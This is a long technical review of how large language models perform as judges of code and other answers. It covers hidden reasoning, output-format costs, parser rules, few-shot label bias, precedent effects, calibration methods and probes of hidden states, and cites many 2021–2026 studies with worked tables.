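Many recent models write long reasoning, which the user may never see, before a short reply. A prompt that demands a single digit therefore does not force them to answer without reasoning first, the way it forced GPT-3.5 to in Li and Shin's experiment.

Reasoning models lead on CodeJudgeBench, which is fairly good evidence that hidden reasoning helps, because a judge that must pick a winner can't raise its score by becoming stricter. Jiang and colleagues found that these models also beat earlier judges prompted to think step by step, and that models specially trained as reasoning judges did no better than general-purpose ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that switching on a model's reasoning raised its average on a multilingual judging test from 75.6 to 84.5. Jiang and colleagues compared whole models, which mixes the effect of hidden reasoning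 with differences in training. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids that problem.

Explaining the verdict before giving it doesn't help every model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges omit the explanation and measured how consistent they remained. Most became less consistent, and one Qwen3 model got 52% worse on the hard cases, but a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. These results don't show whether the verdicts became more or less accurate.

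### What a strict output format costs

Software that calls a judge usually requires the verdict in a fixed form, often JSON, a text format with named fields. The prompt can request the format, or the software can enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. If the answers get worse, constrained decoding seems the more likely cause, since it overrides the model's choice of words.

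*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, on mathematics, science and logic questions. Across six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of properly formatted answers from 56% to 92% but did not make the answers more accurate.

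Requesting a format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy. Hidden reasoning did too, but it made results significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons, compared with 2 of 72 for the second call.

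Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) disputes that such models are unaffected and argues that the loss of accuracy depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's ability. On hard competition mathematics, requiring a detailed JSON form left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89% but cut Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 53%. On an even harder set, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91%, but that difference is only seven of 133 problems and could be chance.

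Both studies tested Haiku, and their results for it conflict less than their titles suggest. Lee and colleagues found no loss with a simple form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and Fan found none with a similarly simple form. Haiku's collapse came with a form whose instructions ran to 1,774 characters and a 2,048-token limit that cut off 49% of its answers. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought Haiku back to 84%. Truncation can't fully explain the losses, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points with the same form without reaching the limit.

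Fan's result for GPT-4o is the closest parallel to a one-token verdict. GPT-4o solved 56% of the problems when it could answer freely, 17% when it had to use a small JSON form with room only for the answer, and 59% when the form also had a field for reasoning. The drop evidently came from the lack of room for reasoning, not from the JSON format.

Neither study tested verdicts on code, and their results don't carry over directly. A model that guesses at a mathematics problem is nearly always wrong, so a loss of reasoning clearly lowers its score. But a model that guesses between "correct" and "wrong" is right half the time on a balanced test. If it favors one verdict, a test where most programs deserve that verdict may hide the loss completely or even raise the score. An accuracy loss on mathematics also doesn't show whether a model judging code in the same format would reject more programs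 or fewer.

### Forcing the first token to be a verdict

Comparing the model's probabilities for the two labels at the first position of its response, and taking the more probable label, gives a verdict with even less compute. This always yields an answer, including when the model would otherwise have written something else, such as "Let's check the loop".

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how often small open models open with a label when asked to compare two responses and answer with exactly one character. The models saw each pair in both orders. On a set of technical questions, Qwen3-8B would have opened with a label in both orders on only 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2.

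On pairs where the Qwen3 models would not have opened with a label, the forced reading picked the same position in both orders 90% of the time, almost always the first. When the models wrote out an answer, they picked the same position in both orders 47.5% of the time. Yet the forced reading changed accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, because the models were close to guessing on those pairs either way. Similarly, when Bouras and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 models to reason step by step, the models accepted much more often, but their balanced accuracy hardly changed.

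Using digits as labels made answers more likely to open with a label, but it didn't improve behaviour. Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write out an answer wherever it didn't open with a label. It still picked the same position in both orders on 78% of pairs labelled 1 and 2, compared with 51% of pairs labelled X and Y. They didn't test code, or labels such as "correct" and "wrong". Still, "reply with one digit" is clearly not a neutral instruction, and two code judges that use different labels may reach different verdicts for that reason alone.

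### When the scoring changes the verdict

A benchmark doesn't score what the model meant. It scores what a small program, the parser, extracts from the answer, and the parser needs a rule for answers that contain no clear verdict. Suppose a judge rejects 60% of faulty programs and 10% of correct ones whenever its answer is usable, but 20% of its answers in both groups are not:

| Treatment of unusable answers | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
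|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Count them as rejections | 68% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Count them as acceptances | 48% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The judge is the same in every row. If a new prompt made it ramble more, the second rule would make it look stricter, and also more accurate if it were tested only on faulty programs. Leaving out the rambling answers can also distort the results, because the hard programs may be the ones that make a judge ramble.

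A share of 20% is high but plausible. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 judgements had no readable verdict, but the share was 23% for the smallest model. The choice of rule changed a model's total error rate by up to 6 percentage points, though by less than 2 for five of the seven models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge's answers failed to parse about 24% of the time. A fixed format that kept the explanation before the verdict reduced this to about zero, so a model can explain its reasoning first and still give a readable answer.

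*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports a test in which models had to say whether functions contained security flaws. About 5,200 answers had no verdict line. Three other models read the full analyses in these answers and took between 44% and 57% of them to mean "vulnerable", so counting them all as vulnerable, or all as not vulnerable, would have got around half wrong. One altered version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both the flawed and the repaired function in 99% of pairs, but the three models reading its analyses agreed with that verdict only about two thirds of the time. It got 0.6% of the pairs right when judged by its verdict lines, compared with 16% to 18% when judged by its analyses.

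Parsers also differ in how they handle answers whose verdict changes partway through. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) generally takes the last verdict in the text, on the theory that it is the model's settled answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), labelled reasons can't override an earlier verdict. An answer that starts with "incorrect" and ends with "correct" could therefore count as an acceptance under the first rule and a rejection under the second. Villuri and colleagues found such reversals in up to 5.5% of the answers they checked, depending on the model.

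Word labels can be misparsed in a way that digits can't, because "incorrect" contains "correct". *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched for "CORRECT" first and so counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The mistake came to light when the parser reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones for a very small model on trivia questions. In a code benchmark, the same bug would turn every rejection into an acceptance. Refusals also need their own category. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates them from malformed answers because a judge that declined to answer hasn't given a verdict that could conflict with another.

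How much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring? A great deal, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, who gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded templates. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. When another model read Gemma's written answers and compared them with the right ones, it fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the second method, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

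A good parser can score answers as well as a model can. For mathematics, where the rules recognised equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity to the prompt whether rules or a model did the scoring. When a change of format produces a huge change in accuracy, it is therefore reasonable to suspect the scoring first.

Parser errors are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's false rejections, though. The rates published in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* imply about 4,500 false rejections under the two longer prompts, across all models and benchmarks, and the study had 4,190 explanations to classify. So in more than nine cases out of ten a model had written something to support its "no", and misread answers could account for only a small part of the total.

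## Does an example teach the task or push the answer?

The solved example in the sample prompt is a function called `larger` that wrongly returns `min(a, b)`. It clarifies the task by showing the model what form its reply should take, that it should compare the code with its description, and that one wrong word is enough to fail a function.

The same case can also steer the answer without clarifying anything. The prompt now contains a "2", which may make the model more likely to write another one. The example also gives the model an obviously broken function to compare the next program with. If the next program is another version of `larger`, the model can reuse the old answer without working out what the new code does.

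These six channels predict different changes in the verdicts. For an example whose answer is "wrong", the predictions are:

| What the example conveys | Role | Effect on correct programs | Effect on faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer format | Clarifies | Fewer unusable answers | Fewer unusable answers |
| Which task is meant | Clarifies | Fewer rejections, or no change | More rejections |
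| How strict to be | Depends | More rejections | More rejections |
| Which answer is common (label bias) | Steers | More rejections | More rejections |
| A bad program for comparison | Steers | Fewer rejections | Fewer rejections |
| A near-copy with a reusable answer | Steers | More rejections of lookalikes | More rejections of lookalikes |

Changes in strictness are the hardest to classify. An example clarifies the task if the prompt leaves the standard vague and the example shows the standard behind the labels. If the example only lowers the model's threshold for rejecting code, the verdicts will look just like those produced by label bias.

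Reusing an example's verdict for a near-copy is a bad way to judge code. A version of `larger` that returns `max(a, b)` differs from the example by one word but should get the opposite verdict. Reusing an answer can be sensible in fields such as law, where similar cases should get similar decisions.

The difference between teaching and steering can be written in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "2" divided by the probability of "1":

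```
log-odds of "2" = evidence of a fault in the program + push from the prompt
```

An example that teaches the task improves discriminability, moving the model's scores for faulty and correct programs further apart. Label bias adds the same amount to every program's score, which shifts the threshold without changing discriminability. When a program is a near-copy of the example, how much the example shifts its score depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

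### What the early studies found

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that the answers in a prompt's examples could strongly influence GPT-3's own answers. One task was to label film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. After three Positive examples and then one Negative, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative. The model tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the prompt (majority label bias) and answers near its end (recency bias), and in this case recency bias had the stronger effect. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy from 54% to 93%.

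With a single example, the biases toward the most frequent and the most recent answer can't offset each other, because both favor the example's answer. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36% without an example to 26% with one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model repeated the example's answer. In Li and Shin's experiment, repeating the example's answer would have raised the score.

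One prompt made GPT-3 label far too many reviews Positive, but the model could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. It would have been right on 94% of them if "Positive" had required a probability of 68% instead of 50%. The log-odds of 68% are about 0.75, so the prompt and the model's own bias together shifted the log-odds towards Positive by roughly that amount.

A year later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported a seemingly contrary result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts that usually contained 16 examples, and performance fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models they tested. The examples still helped because they showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and the format for pairing them. Using example text from an unrelated source lowered performance by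 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The accuracy of a large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, because it followed the reversed labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) repeated the test on the open Llama and Falcon models and found that they usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels.

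The three results are consistent because each team changed something different. Random labels contain no consistent rule, so a model relies on what it already knows about film reviews. Reversing every label creates a consistent rule, which a large enough model can learn from the 16 examples per class that Wei and colleagues usually provided. *Calibrate Before Use* varied how common each label was. Neither of the other two experiments made one label much more common than the other, so neither measured how much a model favors a frequent answer.

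A single example can't establish a rule in this way, because "faulty programs get a 2" and "everything gets a 2" fit it equally well. The finding about frequent and recent answers is therefore the most relevant of the three to a one-shot judge, although it comes from models that weren't trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models could fall to 31% accuracy with reversed labels, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. Instruction tuning evidently made the models rely more on what the label words mean. Labels like "1" and "2" have no such meaning outside the prompt, so a model may have less to rely on.

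*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) investigates the mechanism of in-context learning in two small models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, using the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". It examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling about 1% of the heads cut average accuracy from 88% to 24%. These heads appear to compare the new input with each example and copy the labels of the examples that resemble it most. A label that occurs more often receives more total attention, which would explain majority label bias, and the encoding of position favours nearby examples, which would explain recency bias. If this account holds for larger models, an example that is nearly identical to the program being judged should push the verdict toward its own label more strongly than an unrelated example would.

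### Changing only the balance of the examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested label bias in a model acting as a judge. One model answered questions about short videos, and a second, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference and accepted or rejected it. The judge's prompt contained four solved examples. The study changed these examples while keeping the answers the same, using 200 answers from each of two benchmarks. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

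On the first benchmark, NExT-QA, the human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge's results were as follows, with everything after the acceptance rate calculated from the published error counts:

| Labels of the four examples | Acceptance rate | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 62% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 54% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
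| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 62% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 24% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected. Its c rose by a whole unit, while its d' was within the range of the other three sets, though each d' value is uncertain by about ±0.4. Label bias predicts this result, but mostly "no" examples produced no matching fall in acceptance. The second benchmark, MSVD-QA, showed the same pattern. The judge accepted 83% of the answers after mostly "yes" examples and between 61.5% and 66% after the other sets. People accepted 63.5%.

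Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples reinforce that bias while "no" examples must first overcome it. The NExT-QA figures don't support this very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. The asymmetry could also come from the answers themselves. An example changes a verdict only when the judge was close to undecided. If the judge narrowly rejected many answers and narrowly accepted few, "yes" examples would change many more verdicts than "no" examples, even if both influenced the judge equally strongly. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each answer would show whether this happened, but the experimenters didn't record them.

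Question type is also a confound, because the mostly "yes" set had two examples about the order of events and the other sets had one each. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to matter much, since acceptance differed by only about nine points between question types. That is reasonable, but each skew was tested with only one set of four examples, and those examples differ from the ones in the other sets in every detail of their content.

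A comparison of single examples offers some support. Acceptance rates were 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA for sets with a single "yes" example than for sets with a single "no" example. But there were only two sets of each kind, and on NExT-QA one "yes" example gave a slightly lower rate (58.4%) than one "no" example (58.7%). These rates also come from the full benchmarks, where the example could affect the video model's answers as well as the judge.

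The choice of example made more difference than its label. Across five single examples, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%, compared with 55% for no example. Testing only the most favourable example would have shown a gain of 16 points, but the average gain was about 6 points and was not statistically significant. Li and Shin used one example throughout, so we don't know where their 52-point gain would fall in such a range.

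### Changing only the recorded decisions of similar cases

The judge in that experiment was small and old by late-2026 standards, but current models are also susceptible. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny refund and insurance requests under written rules. Each prompt could include three past cases, and they varied the facts and recorded decisions of those cases separately. They chose requests that were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and created the past cases by changing a few details of the request.

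In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after nine days and three hours of play, because an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. When the prompt included three similar past cases marked DENY, DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts. When the same three cases were marked APPROVE, it approved the request all six times and cited them as a reason.

Switching all three decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 42 to 54 points for DeepSeek, 31 to 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 31 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The ranges cover two collections of policies, of which Haiku judged only one. These are DeepSeek's approval rates on the policies that Yao and colleagues had paraphrased from real companies and agencies:

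| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past cases with facts that support approval | Past cases with facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| DENY | 6% | 29% |

Without any past cases, the rate was 55%.

Reading down the columns shows that the recorded decisions pull new decisions toward them. Reading across the rows shows that the facts of the past cases have the opposite effect, since a request looks weaker next to cases that clearly deserve approval. As a result, three past cases that deserved approval and were recorded as approved lowered approval from 55% to 44% instead of raising it. If code judges behave similarly, showing one a few working programs with the verdict "correct" could make it reject more.

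The push did not simply move the model towards the right answer, as it might have if the stronger cases had revealed what the request lacked. Human annotators decided 40 of the requests from the written rules. The facts lowered approval by about 25 points on the requests the annotators approved and by 23 on those they denied.

The pull of the past decisions depended heavily on how similar the cases were to the request, as the attention mechanism in small models would suggest. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved approval by only 9 points, with an interval that reached zero, compared with 43 points when they were near-copies of the request itself. The push from the facts of the past cases hardly weakened, falling from 29 points to 22. The last two channels in the table at the start of this section therefore seem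 to be separate, with reuse of an answer needing a close match and comparison working with any related case.

Most judgements about code have a definite answer, which close calls about refunds may lack. Yao and colleagues also tested 24 cases that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek's accuracy was 80% without past cases, 94% with three correctly decided ones and 81% with the same three decided wrongly. The difference between the last two is inconclusive because its interval runs from -1.5 to 32 points, but accuracy with wrong decisions was no lower than without past cases. The gain from correct decisions is hard to interpret because the past cases always had the same right answer as the new one, so copying that answer would also have raised accuracy.

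### One example before judging code

Like Li and Shin's experiment, CodeJudge-Eval compared judges with and without a single solved example. Zhao, Luo and colleagues placed the example before the program to be judged. In the easy version, which has three possible answers, the example's answer was "accepted", meaning the program is correct, but the right answer for most of the programs is "other errors". A judge that repeated the example's answer would therefore have been wrong about most of the programs.

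Macro F1 is the benchmark's measure that weights the three answers equally:

| Judge | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, one-shot | Macro F1, zero-shot | Macro F1, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 84.7% | 38.2 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 81.7% | 50.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.1% | 62.0% | 18.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 21.9% | 66.4% | 14.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 10.1% | 11.8 | 10.2 |
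| CodeLlama 7B | 59.8% | 7.9% | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Always "has other errors" | 81.2% | | 29.9 | |
| Always "accepted" | 9.6% | | 5.8 | |

CodeLlama's collapse looks like label bias. Its one-shot scores are close to those of a rule that always answers "accepted", though the published figures don't include the individual answers that would confirm it.

GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction. Its accuracy with the example was 62%, so it must have recognised at least 53% of the programs with other errors, even if it judged every accepted and every non-compiling program correctly. By the same reasoning, it can have recognised at most 47% of them without the example. Seeing one correct program with the answer "accepted" made GPT-3.5 report more faults, which repeating the example's answer can't explain.

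Comparison might explain it, since the next program may look worse after a working one. The example may also have made the task clearer. It didn't fix the format, since only 0.11% of GPT-3.5's answers were unusable before the example was added. The scores also don't show that GPT-3.5 became much better at telling good code from bad. Always giving the verdict "has other errors" yields a macro F1 of 29.9, so giving it more often could account for most of GPT-3.5's rise to 35.6 and all of Qwen2's rise.

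GPT-4o's gain was different because its accuracy barely changed, so it must have handled the two rarer answers better. Its zero-shot scores were not far from those of the constant rule, so an "accepted" example may have helped by making it slightly less likely to report errors.

Llama 3.1 8B shows that a model can learn the format without judging any better. In the hardest version of the test, which has nine possible answers, 48% of its zero-shot replies contained no usable answer. Some contained new code instead of a verdict. The example cut the share of unusable replies to 12%, but accuracy went from 9.0% to 8.8%.

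Zhao, Luo and colleagues found that performance on the easy version declined substantially with two or three examples instead of one, and they suggest that longer prompts interfere with reasoning. They also tried one example with the reasoning written out. This helped the stronger models in the harder versions, but in the easy version GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 52.5 to 40.0, which they attribute to the task not needing detailed analysis. However, the new example was a faulty program labelled "has other errors", while the earlier one was labelled "accepted", so the label changed when the reasoning was added. GPT-4o ended up close to its zero-shot score, which is roughly what would happen if the "accepted" label had caused the earlier gain.

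Examples don't reliably help with finding mistakes outside code either. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether mathematical questions contained errors such as contradictory conditions. With three examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on 200 hard questions fell by 4.5 percentage points and Qwen2.5-72B's by 3.5. These drops amount to nine and seven questions, so they could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a large benefit.

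### Examples for models that reason

Strong recent models seem to need examples less. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which covers tasks such as sorting news by topic, four examples typically improved GPT-5.2 by 1% to 3% but often improved the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions to math problems gave strong models little or no advantage over a prompt without them, even when a more capable model had written the solutions.

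Examples can also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved every problem in the basic condition of *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about altered everyday situations. With examples, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the situation. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, suggests one possible reason. Its three examples gave only final answers, and models did notably worse with them on mathematics and science, perhaps because they copied the format and skipped the reasoning. The same examples helped most models answer questions and summarise texts. An example that shows only a program and the score "2" could also lead a code judge to cut its reasoning short, though neither benchmark tested this.

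Examples do help on some tasks. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 completed 84% of one type of task with examples and 64% without. Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't reason first, also reached 84% with examples but only 11% without. The benefit probably depends on how much the model needs to learn from the prompt. A demonstration can teach a model a lot about operating an unfamiliar environment, but little about sorting news stories, which it already knows how to do. Judging code by clear criteria is probably closer to sorting news stories, and judging it by vague criteria is probably somewhere in between.

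Past decisions in the prompt can still steer a model that reasons before answering. When Yao and colleagues let DeepSeek reason for up to 16,000 tokens, switching the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by 38 percentage points, compared with 55 without reasoning. This reduction is uncertain because reasoning also lowered the approval rate without past cases from 54% to 25%, which changed how many requests were close calls.

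### Why did one "wrong" example move GPT-3.5 so far?

One solved case raised GPT-3.5's rejection rate on mutants from 33% to 85%. But the judge in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* rejected no more answers after three "no" examples and one "yes" than after two of each. Examples can push a judge towards rejection as well as acceptance. In the refund experiment, DENY labels lowered approval by 28 to 31 points compared with unlabelled cases, while APPROVE labels raised it by only 11 to 14.

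One difference is that those three refund cases all had the same decision, as a single example must. The mostly "no" set included a "yes", which showed the judge that both answers were in use. But showing only one answer can't be enough by itself to push the judge toward it. Ahmad and colleagues tried two "no" examples, each on its own. Compared with no example, they changed acceptance by +4 and -2 points on one benchmark and by -1 and -13 on the other.

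The example's position probably matters more. The closing "2" in Li and Shin's prompt came right before GPT-3.5's answer, where recency bias should be strongest. Similarity may also have contributed, since the example and the mutants are all short functions with one altered detail. However, the refund results suggest that it added little, because an example about a different problem is more like the cases from another request than like a true near-copy.

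The two experiments also made different comparisons. Li and Shin compared one example with none, so their gain includes whatever any example would teach. Both of the video judge's prompts had four examples, so the difference between their results excludes whatever both sets taught. Examples also had less to teach the video judge, because it had a reference answer and defined categories of match, while GPT-3.5 had only the vague instruction to look for any minor inconsistency.

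Finally, better judgement raises the mutation score but can leave the acceptance rate on a mixture of right and wrong answers unchanged, because the judge may accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

On CodeJudge-Eval, a later version of GPT-3.5 reported more faults after an example whose answer was the opposite of the one in Li and Shin's mutation study. This is the best evidence that GPT-3.5 did more than repeat the example's digit in their study. Seeing a solved case, whatever its label, seems to have made this model family more likely to report faults. That could reflect a better grasp of the task or only a lower threshold, and the results don't separate the two because most of the programs in both tests were faulty. Repeating the mutation study with a correct program and the answer "1" as its example would have settled part of the question. If the score had still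 risen to around 85, the closing "2" could not have been the main cause of the original rise.

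## What do answer probabilities and internal states reveal beyond the verdict?

A verdict records only which answer was more probable. Suppose a judge must answer "Yes" if a program correctly adds x and y and "No" if it doesn't, and gives these invented probabilities:

| Program | Truth | Probability of "Yes" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return x + y` | Correct | 45% | No |
| `return sum([x, y])` | Correct | 35% | No |
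| `return x - y` | Faulty | 10% | No |

The judge rejects all three programs, so its verdicts don't distinguish between them. But it assigns higher probabilities to both correct programs than to the faulty one. Lowering the acceptance threshold from 50% to 25% gets all three right without changing the model or the prompt.

This works only if the judge ranks the programs correctly. Suppose it also gives 40% to `return abs(x) + y`, which fails when x is negative. That score falls between those of the two correct programs, so no cut-off classifies all four correctly.

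### Estimating the cut-off without labels

Anyone with enough labelled programs can find a good cut-off by trying several. Calibration methods try to find one without labels, by estimating how much the prompt biases the model towards one answer regardless of the program.

Contextual calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use*, tests the model on an input with no content. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 one Negative and one Positive example, then put "N/A" where the next film review should go. GPT-3 should have given both answers equal probability, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this bias, the method divides each answer's probability on a real input by its probability on the empty one, then picks the answer with the larger result.

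Say the addition judge gives the empty case 20% for "Yes" and 80% for "No":

```
                     "Yes"                "No"
return x + y         0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25   0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69   accept
return sum([x, y])   0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75   0.65 / 0.80 = 0.81   accept
return x - y         0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50   0.90 / 0.80 = 1.13   reject
```

The division lowers the cut-off for a "Yes" verdict from an original probability of 50% to 20%, which adds about 1.39 to every program's log-odds of "Yes". Like any shift of the threshold, this leaves the order of the programs and the AUROC unchanged, so calibration can remove label bias but can't improve discrimination, and the faulty `abs(x) + y` would still pass.

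The method's weak point is that the empty case may not be neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that it misleads on tasks that compare two texts, because the model tends to treat "N/A" and "N/A" as matching. A code judge also compares two texts, a description and a program. If the empty case gave "Yes" 60%, the cut-off would move to 60% and the judge would go on rejecting everything. Or the model might reasonably decide that "N/A" isn't a working program, which would lower the cut-off.

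Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) create 20 of these random-word inputs, each as long as a typical input, and average the resulting probabilities. In a hate speech task with two almost equally common classes, GPT-J favored neither label when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words from the dataset. Correcting for this bias raised GPT-J's average score on 24 classification tasks by 20%.

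Shuffled fragments of programs almost never run, so a judge that answers "No" to them is right, but the method would count that good judgement as bias. Zhou and colleagues also found that random words could fail on paired texts.

Their own method, batch calibration, averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability in each case. For the three addition programs in the table, this puts the cut-off at about 27%, which again sorts them correctly.

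Batch calibration treats the average probability of "Yes" across a batch as the neutral point, which works only if the batch contains a reasonable mix of correct and faulty programs. Li and Shin's scored programs were all faulty. If an excellent judge gave them between 2% and 20% for "Yes", it would reject every one, but batch calibration would accept roughly half of them. An average of 10% could mean either that the prompt leans heavily towards "No" or that nearly all the programs are broken.

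Leave-one-out calibration uses the solved examples already in the prompt. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, remove one example, ask the model to judge it with the others still in place, and repeat this for each example. They average the probabilities within each label first and then across labels, so that one correct program counts as much as three faulty ones:

```
bias estimate = 1/2 × (average over correct examples + average over faulty examples)
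```

The method does not work with a single example. Removing that example leaves a zero-shot prompt, which lacks the influence the method should measure. The estimate also comes from one program with one label, and a low probability of "Yes" for a faulty program may just reflect good judgement. The method therefore could not have corrected Li and Shin's one-shot prompt. Reif and Schwartz found that 4 examples were often enough to match the next best method, and that 8 or 16 gave clearly better results.

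In tests of ten models on 279 tasks, contextual calibration, an older method, gave little or no gain. It made label bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions, as most code judges are. Even leave-one-out calibration left considerable differences in accuracy between classes.

More recently, *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested calibration on yes/no judgements about whether short stretches of computer log files showed a fault. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the balance of answers more even, although the benchmark has equal numbers of normal and faulty cases, which should suit batch calibration. Any of these methods might not work on a code judge, so it is worth checking them on some labelled programs first.

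### Verdicts, probabilities and probes on the same programs

Viola Campos, Thomas Klassert and Adrian Ulges compared these signals on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026). Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem and then judged their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries. gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, but the researchers made it answer immediately.

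Balanced accuracy ranged from 57% to 74%. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss was much too strict. It accepted only 45% of its own programs, although 80% passed the tests. These figures imply that it rejected about half of the working programs and accepted about a quarter of the faulty ones.

To reach a verdict, the model also computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at each layer for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. Campos and colleagues trained theirs on 512 correct and 512 faulty programs, using the hidden state from just before the model answers.

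The table gives AUROC for telling correct programs from faulty ones. For a bare verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so all three columns are on the same scale:

| Judge and benchmark | Verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
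| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(The verdict column comes from one split of the data and the others are averages over three, so small differences mean little.)

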